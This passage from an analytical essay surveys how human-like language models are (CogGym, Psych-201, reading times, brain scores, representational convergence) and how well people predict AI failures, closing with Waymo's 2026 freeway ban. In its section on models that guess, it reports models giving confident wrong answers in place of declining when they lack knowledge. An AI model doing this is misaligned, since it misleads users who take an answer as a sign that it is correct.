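Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to put such findings in order. They start from the view that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three tiers:

| Tier | What the network has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that unites many appearances of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Links between features that record facts and keep up with changes | The board inside Othello-GPT |
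| Principled | A compact mechanism that replaces many memorised facts | A network after "grokking" |

Grokking occurs when a network that has for a long time seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right as well. A researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. When a network groks, it usually also becomes simpler inside, as if LOOK-UP, the program that stored a table of falling times, had turned into EQUATION.

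A sceptic can object that a feature may match the Golden Gate Bridge without being about it. Any system that predicts text efficiently will contain quantities that track whatever produced the text, just as the length of a column of mercury tracks the temperature. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a feature counts as a representation only if it helps cause the network's behaviour and the network's success depends on it, which interventions are meant to test. This is a good answer to the worry that features merely correlate with things, but it won't persuade someone like Searle, who thinks that no arrangement of causes in a computer program amounts to understanding.

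Some cases also don't fit the tiers well. Claude's method of addition is more than a list of memorised sums, but it isn't the general rule. Finding a high-tier mechanism in a network also doesn't show that the mechanism produced a particular answer, because networks keep their cruder shortcuts, as Othello-GPT did late in the game. Beckmann and Queloz accept this and say it affects how far people can trust such models.

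A more serious problem is that the tiers rank a network by the structure it contains, not by how reliably it uses that structure. In their 2026 paper with Freitas, Beckmann and colleagues therefore recommend asking how well a network carries out each part of modelling its world, rather than only whether it has a world model. Judged this way, the random-wandering taxi network has an excellent map and a good compass but loses track of its position on long, unusual rides.

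## Do models become more human-like as they become more capable?

Larger models' answers are closer to people's on average, but this resemblance grows far more slowly than the models' skill at mathematics and programming. Post-training tends to make models worse at predicting what a person will do. Comparisons with reading speeds, brain activity and other networks give mixed results, which depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

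### Answers to 258 psychology experiments

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 experiments that psychologists had already run on people. The experiments come from 100 papers and cover everyday reasoning about things like how objects will move, what a character knows and who deserves the blame for an accident. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so the benchmark measures whether a model answers as people do.

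The models received the same instructions as the participants and answered each question ten times. The researchers then compared averages. If *h* is the list of people's average answers in an experiment and *m* is the list of a model's average answers, the fit is

*R*² = corr(*h*, *m*)²,

where corr is the ordinary correlation. A score of 0 means that the model's answers are no help in predicting which questions people rate higher, and 1 means that the two lists line up perfectly. The measure ignores the overall level. If people rate the blame in three stories at 20, 40 and 60, and a model rates it at 50, 60 and 70, *R*² is still 1. For multiple-choice questions, the lists contain the share of answers that went to each option.

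Even a model that imitated people perfectly would score below 1, because the average of a few dozen participants depends partly on who took part. To estimate a ceiling, Wu and colleagues randomly split each experiment's participants into two halves and correlated the two halves' averages. Half a group gives a noisier average than the whole group, so they corrected the correlation *r* to 2*r* / (1 + *r*) before squaring it. If the halves correlate at 0.93, the corrected correlation is 0.96 and the ceiling, its square, is 0.93.

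| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human ceiling | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in all three columns, although only Gemini and Qwen models have scores for video.

The true gap may be larger or smaller than the one in the table. Wu and colleagues could calculate the ceiling only for experiments with enough data on individual participants, and the best video score on those experiments was 0.23. But the ceiling is also set high, because it compares two halves of the same group of people. When the researchers reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the old ones with an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini's answers. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini came closer to the original participants than the new participants did.

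Fit clearly rises with size, with a correlation of 0.81 for text among open-weight models. Once the researchers allowed for size, newer models showed no clear improvement on text or images, and only a slight one on video. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.52 on text, while the much more capable GPT-5.2 scored 0.51. On images, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Over the same two years, by contrast, models went from mediocre to nearly perfect on several standard math and programming tests.

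None of the 50 models is newer than April 2026, so the study leaves out GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable. Fit could have jumped since then, though the earlier trend gives no reason to expect it.

### Where models and people disagree

Some of the disagreements are plain mistakes by the models. In one experiment, participants saw an object under a cloth and had to say which of two uncovered objects it was. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, because the draped cloth had the outline of one. In another experiment, pirates walk past a treasure map without picking it up and start digging. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, and rated their knowledge at 82 out of 100 on average. Claude Opus 4.7 rated it at 28 and GPT-5.2 at 36.

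Other differences between models and people are harder to call mistakes. Participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and had to judge whether the same unknown program was likely to produce 41. Only 18% of people thought so, but every run of Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 answered yes, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. That rule is sensible, but people seem to have hedged between it and another sensible idea, that the program produces numbers in the teens and thirties.

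The researchers picked these cases because the models did badly on them, so the cases aren't typical. Gemini matched people least well on physical reasoning, which fits the trouble models have with pictures and moving objects. Claude and Gemini tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, so switching to another company's model probably won't help much.

A model might do well because it has read the original papers. When the researchers showed Gemini the materials from 175 experiments, it named the exact paper for 29 of them. But the fit was not clearly better for experiments whose titles it recalled more accurately, so memory probably explains little of the score.

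### How a model can become more correct and less human

Suppose a shop raises the price of a $100 jacket by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The jacket now costs $96. Suppose also that, out of 100 people, 60 answer $100 and 40 answer $96. Here are three invented models:

| | Probability it gives to "$100" | Probability it gives to "$96" | People who chose its favourite answer | Average penalty |
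|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 60% | 40% | 60 | 0.67 |
| Overconfident imitator | 99% | 1% | 60 | 1.85 |
| Good student | 1% | 99% | 40 | 2.77 |

The penalty is the same −log *p* that developers use in training, applied to the answer each person chose and averaged over the 100 people. The good student nearly always gets the price right but predicts people's answers worst of the three.

Greater accuracy makes a model less human-like only where people tend to be wrong, and more human-like on questions that most people get right. Wu and colleagues found some evidence of the second effect in the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People got 79% right and Gemini got 73%, and Gemini's answers resembled people's most in the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. So superhuman reasoning doesn't explain the poor fit between Gemini's answers and people's in those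 experiments, though 11 is a small sample.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used the same penalty on a much larger scale. Their collection, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. In a typical task, a participant presses one key for a real English word such as "seaplane" and another for an invented one such as "bunkpunk". The researchers gave a model the transcript of an experiment up to each response and looked at the probability it assigned to the key the person pressed.

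They then compared base models with their post-trained versions. For each experiment they calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. A positive *d* here means post-training made the model worse at predicting people. The average *d* was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

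The effect has grown in Alibaba's Qwen models, even though the base models have become better at predicting people with each generation:

| Generation | Average *d* for instruction training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

By convention, even a *d* of 0.2 counts as small. But the result is convincing because the base model did better in almost every direct comparison across three model families.

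In experiments with a fixed set of choices, Binz and colleagues found that models' favourite answers matched people's less often after post-training. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because making a model's probabilities more extreme, as in the overconfident imitator, doesn't change its favourite answer. Post-training must also change which answers models favour, as in the good student. Post-trained models do usually give more extreme probabilities, however, so overconfidence may still account for much of the overall drop in similarity to people.

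The losses were largest in reasoning and language tasks. Reasoning tasks fit the jacket example, because developers reward correct answers where people use rules of thumb. Language tasks are close to what a base model first learns to do, so further training can undo more of what it learned.

A common remedy is to describe the person the model should imitate. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, but this made almost no difference (*d* between −0.02 and 0.02). Such descriptions may still help a model reproduce a group's average answers, which is easier than predicting one person's.

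### Why the two studies seem to disagree

CogGym suggests that models are slowly becoming more human-like, while Psych-201 suggests that developers are making them less so through post-training. Both can be true, because CogGym compares finished models with one another, nearly all of them post-trained, and Psych-201 compares each model with the version that existed before post-training. Suppose a new generation gains five points of human-likeness from better training on text, then loses two in post-training, where the previous generation lost only one. The new model is still more human-like than its predecessor, even though it lost more in post-training.

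If the losses keep growing, they could cancel the gains. This might be why GPT-5.2 fits people's answers to text questions no better than GPT-4o does, and why newer models in CogGym rarely beat older ones of the same size. But that is a guess, because CogGym includes no base versions of these models and OpenAI has not released any.

The measures differ too. *R*² compares averages and does not penalise overconfident predictions, whereas −log *p* penalises them heavily. CogGym is mostly judgements about everyday scenes, while much of Psych-201 involves gambling, learning from rewards and recognising words. CogGym also requires answers in a strict format, which post-training makes easier to produce. Some of larger models' advantage may come from following the instructions better.

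### Training a model to be more human-like

Post-training doesn't have to reduce human-likeness. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that researchers trained further on Psych-101, an earlier and smaller collection of human responses. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted people's responses better than the base model did on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data. The average improvement (*d* = 0.28, standard error 0.10) was larger than any of the average losses above.

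The improvement did not carry over to CogGym, where Centaur scored 0.42 on text and the ordinary instruction-trained version of the same Llama model scored 0.48. Centaur may have done worse because it never learned to follow instructions as an assistant does. It may also have learned mainly about the kinds of experiment in its training data.

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, trained image-reading models on a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. Earlier researchers had used 4.7 million such choices to describe objects along 66 dimensions, such as how metallic they are. For each choice, the team estimated which dimension mattered most and trained the model to give a reason based on it, followed by the human answer. The trained models agreed with people on 56% to 57% of new choices, compared with 33% for guessing.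 Their internal states also became more similar to patterns in brain scans of people looking at pictures.

The training had mixed effects on other abilities. The largest model's score rose from 53% to 58% on one general test with images but fell from 87% to 84% on another. The experiment shows that developers can teach models to choose more as people do. It is weaker evidence that the models learned people's reasons, because the written reasons came from another language model, which had to explain the estimated dimension.

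### Reading speed

People slow down at words they don't expect. If a model's predictions resemble a reader's, its probabilities should help predict how long the reader spends on each word. To test this, researchers calculate each word's surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the word based on the preceding words. They then check how much surprisal improves a prediction based on simpler measures such as the word's length and frequency.

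Among the small language models of the 2010s, those that were better at predicting the next word generally also predicted human reading times better. That trend later reversed, and in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that larger models predicted reading times worse than smaller ones. A large model is trained on so much text that it can predict many rare words and names that slow a human reader down.

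The reversal also occurs while a single model is learning. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that models' fit to reading times peaked early in training, then levelled off or fell while the models kept getting better at predicting text. In most of the reading data, the peak came at about the time when parts of the network suddenly learned to track grammar and to continue patterns from earlier in the text. Switching off individual parts afterwards had mixed effects. When the researchers discouraged such parts from forming, the later decline was smaller, which suggests that their formation helps to cause it.

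In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier studies were mistaken to take probabilities only from a network's last layer. They took the numbers from a middle layer and fed them directly into the network's final step, which turns them into probabilities for the next word. They tested 21 models with between 14 million and 66 billion weights.

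The inner layers usually predicted reading better than the last layer, and when the researchers used each model's best layer, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones. Which layers predicted best depended on the measure. For one set of stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of ordinary reading times about three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. For a slower task on the same stories, in which readers choose between two possible next words, the last fifth improved predictions about twenty times as much as the first.

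Early layers use less of the preceding text. That may be why they match fast reading, since people can hold only a limited amount of text in mind. This is roughly what we would expect from Griffiths's argument about human limits.

Choosing each model's best layer gives deeper models more chances of a good score by luck, because they have more layers to choose from. Luck doesn't seem to explain the main result, though, because typically around 80% of a large model's inner layers beat the best last-layer score in its family. But larger models still did worse on one of the word-choice datasets and in several of the 13 languages that the researchers tested. All the models are old, so this study doesn't show whether the pattern holds for current ones.

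Even where the fit returns, it appears only in the network's inner layers. Users see output from the last layer, after the model has applied knowledge and memory that no human reader has.

### Brain activity

Researchers can also compare a model's internal states directly with brain activity. People read or listen to a text in a scanner, the model processes the same text, and the researchers fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal states. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is called the brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain.

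Larger models usually get higher brain scores. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found that each doubling of model size adds about the same amount to the score. But a larger model also represents each word with a longer list of numbers, which gives the formula more inputs for predicting brain activity. When Lin, Zhu and Schuler compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

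Other results in the review also cast doubt on whether capability drives the match. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child might encounter, had nearly the highest brain score they could get. Training on billions of words made the model better at predicting text but hardly more brain-like. Evidence on post-training is mixed. One group found that instruction training raised the match by 6% on average, while another found no significant benefit after accounting for model size.

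López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally, though not uniformly, supports a link between capability and brain-like representations. That seems a little too strong, because much of the trend may come from longer lists of numbers. Their finding that middle layers tend to match the brain better than the last layer looks firmer, and it agrees with the work on reading.

### Do all good networks become alike?

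The review treats the brain as a test of a broader idea. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it are like two shadows of one scene, so networks that learn well from either should represent the scene in similar ways. The idea is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it comes with a way to measure how similar the networks' representations are.

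Huh and colleagues gave another reason to expect convergence. Each new task that a network has to perform rules out some ways of organising information. Networks that perform thousands of tasks therefore have fewer options left and are more likely to organise information in the same way.

To measure similarity, take a collection of pictures with captions. For picture *i*, find the *k* other pictures that an image network represents most similarly, and call this set *A*(*i*). For its caption, find the *k* captions that a language model represents most similarly, and call the matching set *B*(*i*). The score for that item is the share of neighbours in common,

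*s*(*i*) = |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*,

and the overall score is the average over all the items. If *k* is 10 and a picture of a lighthouse shares two neighbours with its caption, the item scores 0.2.

Using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues found that better language models were more similar to image networks, although the language models had not been trained on pictures. Among 78 image networks, those that could do more tasks were also more similar to each other. However, the similarity between language and image networks was low, reaching at most about 0.16 out of 1, where chance would give about 0.01.

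Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size inflates many similarity scores. Longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance, and comparing more layers makes a chance match more likely. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores many times and measured how far the true score exceeded the shuffled ones. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those items are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker version the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

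Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement about nearest neighbours. With 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be just another vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer, so two networks can agree without having much in common. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in an image network may be a different car seen from the same angle, while in a language model it is the same make seen from any angle.

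When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The similarity between two image networks stayed stable as the collection grew, so the fall reflects a real difference between what networks learn from pictures and from text, not just a stricter test. Recent language models had also stopped getting steadily closer to image networks. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but organise the details differently.

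The latest papers suggest that much of the disagreement is about what should count as similar. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that networks become more alike in how they relate items to one another, both locally and across the whole collection, but that the trend is weaker when distances must also match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing two networks by the whole set of similarity tests they pass, since a single test can mislead.

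This is modest evidence that models develop human-like concepts. Networks trained on very different data share the sort of broad categories that people use, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions, so the shared categories may partly reflect those choices. Two networks can also be similar to each other without being similar to people.

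### What a match with people can show

Even if a future model reached the human ceiling on every one of these tests, the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest would deny that this was evidence of human cognition. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), they and several colleagues argue that human-like thinking should produce human-like behaviour, but that other processes could produce it too. A printed tide table, for example, closely matches the sea's rise and fall without reproducing the physical process that causes it.

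They also argue that no one could feasibly train a system to reproduce human behaviour in full, because the computing required would grow too large. If they are right, some gap will always remain, but their argument doesn't rule out much higher scores than today's on tests like CogGym.

The logical point is correct, but "no evidence" is too strong as a general rule. A match is some evidence of a shared process if it would be surprising without one. If a system that had never encountered human answers made the same unusual mistakes as people, a shared process would be a reasonable explanation. This reasoning applies poorly to language models because they have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. It applies even less well to Centaur, because its developers trained it specifically to reproduce people's responses.

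A system can produce a human-like set of answers from knowledge about people, without reaching each answer as a person would. In CogGym, when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered as if it were a participant, its ten answers to a question varied only 38% as much as people's answers did. Wu and colleagues then asked it to estimate how a group of people would answer, and its estimates matched the actual spread of human answers much more closely. Its median distance from that spread on text fell from 0.29 to 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match.

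When a system writes fluently, people easily assume it has a human-like mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They warn that human-like performance does not necessarily mean a human-like mind, and that people may respond to a machine as if it had one even when they know it is a machine.

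A mismatch between a model's answers and people's is often easier to interpret than a match. If a model repeatedly identifies a covered bicycle as a table when nearly everyone sees a bicycle, it differs from people in some way that affects its answers, whether in its visual processing or its reasoning.

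## Can people predict where an AI system will fail?

People predict an AI system's failures badly when they judge it as they would a person, inferring from one success what else it can do. They predict better when somebody has measured how often the system fails in the conditions where they plan to use it. These predictions matter because nobody can check everything a system does, so people check where they expect mistakes.

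### Why resemblance helps

If a new colleague drafts a good contract, you can safely assume she can read a calendar, because abilities cluster in people. Practically everyone who learns contract law has already learned to read dates, so success at the harder task is good evidence that a person can do the easier one.

In Harvard University's article, Vafa gives an example of people making the same kind of inference about a machine. A language model asked in what order to balance a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass will answer correctly, although the question is presumably new to it. Vafa finds it natural for people to conclude that the model must have a mental model of the world like their own. A person who gave that answer could safely be trusted to stack shelves. The answer is weaker evidence of what else a language model can do, because its abilities may not go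 together the way a person's do.

The habit of assuming that others have minds like our own is hard to drop, and it usually works for predicting other people. Freire and colleagues review the idea that it has evolutionary roots, since it helps social animals anticipate what others will do.

When two systems have the same error rate, people can catch more of the errors from the one whose failures they can predict. Suppose each system reads 10,000 invoices and gets 2% of them wrong. A clerk has time to check 1,000 and picks the ones that look hard, such as faded scans and handwritten corrections. All of system A's mistakes are on those, so the clerk can catch them. System B misreads clean, ordinary invoices whenever the order number looks like a price, and the clerk doesn't check those.

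| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before checking | 200 | 200 |
| Mistakes among the 1,000 invoices the clerk checks | 200 | 0 |
| Mistakes that remain | 0 | 200 |

If the clerk checked 1,000 invoices at random instead, she would find about 20 mistakes with either system. With luck, she would notice what system B's mistakes had in common and could then search for the rest. Until someone finds that pattern, she would be better off with a system that made twice as many mistakes but made them where she expected.

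### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put this idea into a formula. A benchmark score is

Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*),

where *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model gets question *x* right and 0 if it doesn't, and *p*(*x*) is how often *x* comes up in the test. When people use a model, they choose what to give it, so the score that matters to them is

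Σ *h*(*x*) *t*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is how often people hand *x* to that particular model. A better model can do worse on the second score if its successes tempt people into giving it the wrong questions.

In their example, two models never make a mistake in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, strangely, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Anyone who tries the first model soon sees its limits, uses it only for arithmetic and gets only correct answers. The second seems as capable as a mathematician. If its users give it equal numbers of problems in all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong, although it can do everything the first model can and more.

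The researchers ran a survey to find out how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all, but the changes they did make followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it picked the right one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to wrong answers than to right ones, with an average 46% chance of changing their estimate after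 a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. When a model fails an easy question, people also become less confident that it can answer hard ones, which would be reasonable if it were a student. With a model, this habit can also lead to too little trust. For example, someone who sees a chatbot recommend walking to the car wash may wrongly decide that it can't do mathematics.

The researchers then compared these expectations with what eight models could do. Let *b* be the chance of success that people would expect after seeing one answer, and let *y* be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each question earns

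*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

so expectations score well if they are high where the model is right and low where it is wrong. The number α sets how much worse it is to rely on a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. It corresponds to a threshold of α / (1 + α), the confidence a user would need before relying on the model. The table shows four of the models, with scores rescaled so that 1 is perfect.

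| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable model tested, ranked first when both kinds of error counted equally and last when mistakes counted very heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

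That conclusion is too strong, because the scores in the last column are almost equal and rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would expect. The rescaling also means that, at the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, and the number of those questions hardly affects it. A model that fails 20 questions in 100 can score the same as one that fails 60. The last column shows that people would have given each of the eight models, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was the more dangerous model to use. Still, GPT-4's mistakes were far from obvious in advance, and its greater ability had not made them any easier to foresee.

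Some of the failures look familiar. The larger Llama-2 model calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a sum wrong. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but misjudged which of two simple stories involved doing something wrong. All these models are long out of date, and we can't infer anything about today's models from their ranking. How people generalise has probably changed less, though some users must have learned by now that chatbots' abilities are uneven.

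### No safe range of easy questions

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compares older and newer versions of three families of models. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but the researchers found no range of easy questions on which the larger models made no mistakes. This is evidence against trusting a model on easy questions and checking it only on hard ones.

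Larger models were also more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline to answer, and people were not very good at spotting the wrong answers, according to a summary by Library Learning Space (2024). Schellaert concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that users can't be expected to correct the errors, because they rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty.

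People also make slips on easy questions, as the human raters in the car wash study did, so requiring a range of questions with no errors is a demanding standard. But people know roughly what human slips look like, and they expect more of them when someone is tired or in a hurry.

The 2024 study's results for particular models are out of date. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples of the same problems in models released too late for the paper, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common a problem is. Newer models make fewer mistakes on easy written questions, though even the best still missed some on BrainBench and SimpleBench. This improvement makes models more useful but doesn't make their remaining mistakes easier to predict. Mollick found the unevenness of Claude Fable 5.2 harder to describe than that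 of earlier models.

### Models that guess

A system whose failures are unpredictable would still be easy to use if it indicated when a task was beyond its ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of the questions it did not answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The first figure below comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

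| Model | How often it guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

To see what this means for a user, imagine two models that each get 60 questions out of 100 right. One guesses on 59% of the other 40, which adds about 24 wrong answers, so only 71% of the answers it gives are right. The other guesses on 4% and adds about two, so 97% of its answers are right. An accuracy score would rank them equal. (A model can also get a low rate by declining too readily, but then it loses questions that it could have got right.)

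The spread between the models suggests that more capable models need not show the tendency Zhou and colleagues found. Developers can evidently train models to decline to answer. But a user who is used to Gemini 4 Argon and switches to GPT-6.2 Astra will be too trusting if they take getting an answer as a sign that it is correct.

The wording of a language model's answer gives little indication of whether it is correct. When a person gives a fluent, detailed reply, it usually reflects some knowledge of the subject, and most people hesitate when they are making something up. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is making something up. Freire and colleagues warn against seeing a mind behind fluent language, and add that better performance could strengthen this illusion. If so, a model's style will become more persuasive even where its answers have not become more reliable.

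### Waymo on the freeway

Driverless cars are the clearest recent example of AI that does well on average but fails in strange ways. Like chatbot users, their passengers must decide how far to trust a machine that performs very well most of the time.

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes the incidents behind the order. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

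In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in May, in some cases past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company paused freeway rides, made changes to fix the problem and gradually brought the service back from late July. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in eleven more incidents in closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or an injury. In late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but it had no lasting remedy, so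 it kept them off freeways for the time being.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and that most of the violations happened after the company updated its software to prevent them. The fix seems to have fallen short, as one did for KataGo, whose developers trained it on some ring-shaped groups and found that it still mishandled others. The two failures may have different causes.

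By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Serious-injury crashes were 95% less frequent. The human figure includes an upward adjustment for crashes not reported to the police, but without it the reduction would still be about three quarters. The human figure also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the gap would be smaller if Waymo were compared only with careful, sober drivers.

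The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a large advantage as well. Over roughly 50 million miles it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which is 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The city figures, which come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), agree less well with the company's:

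| | Fewer injury crashes, according to Waymo | Lower crash rate, according to the Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

One possible reason for the gap in San Francisco is that Waymo weights its figures for human drivers towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. Either way, the cars crash much less often than people do.

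The record and the ban are compatible. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles to analyse separately, so the 82% isn't direct evidence about the roads where these failures happened. Even a freeway comparison would have left them out, because it would count only crashes, not cars that drive through a construction site and frighten workers without hitting anyone.

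Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle the challenging situations that people handle. This argument is good for common situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but poor for rare ones, since a car could mishandle every police traffic break it met and still have an excellent average. After fifty smooth rides, a passenger would hardly expect the car to try to overtake a police blockade, because a person who drove that well would know what the patrol cars were doing.

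People drive into construction zones too, and the regulator's statement gives no human rate for comparison. The ban may have been stricter than the relative risks justified. But road crews have little idea what will send a Waymo into a closed lane, whereas they can usually guess which human drivers to watch out for.

### Trust without resemblance

People can still trust a system that does not resemble them. A thermometer works nothing like a nurse's hand, but it is a more trustworthy guide to temperature. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. In both cases trust came from measurement, and it would be odd to demand more of an AI system. Waymo's record on city streets is a better reason to ride in its cars than any resemblance between its software and a human driver.

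The reply is right, but a record only supports trust in conditions like those that produced it. Medicine labels list who should not take the drug, and doctors don't assume that a drug tested on adults is safe for babies. Waymo's record is similarly limited because it excludes freeways. It is harder to write such a label for a general-purpose language model, because people give it tasks that nobody has tested, and it is often unclear whether a new task is similar to an old one. Human intuitions about similarity failed in Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan's survey.

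The record also has to be long enough. If a system gets *n* independent cases right in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Three hundred correct answers are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and someone who begins to trust a chatbot after twenty good answers has ruled out only rates above about 14%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 cases without a failure. Someone would also have to notice any failure that happened, and a wrong figure in a long report, unlike a crash, may never be noticed.

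Another advantage of medicines is that the pill stays the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, so the miles driven two years ago may come from a different product. Waymo pools data across software versions because splitting it would leave too little for each, and replies that most of the miles are recent. That is reasonable if updates only improve the driving. Language models change even faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a user who had learned where the first one failed had at most five months to use that knowledge before the newer version came out.

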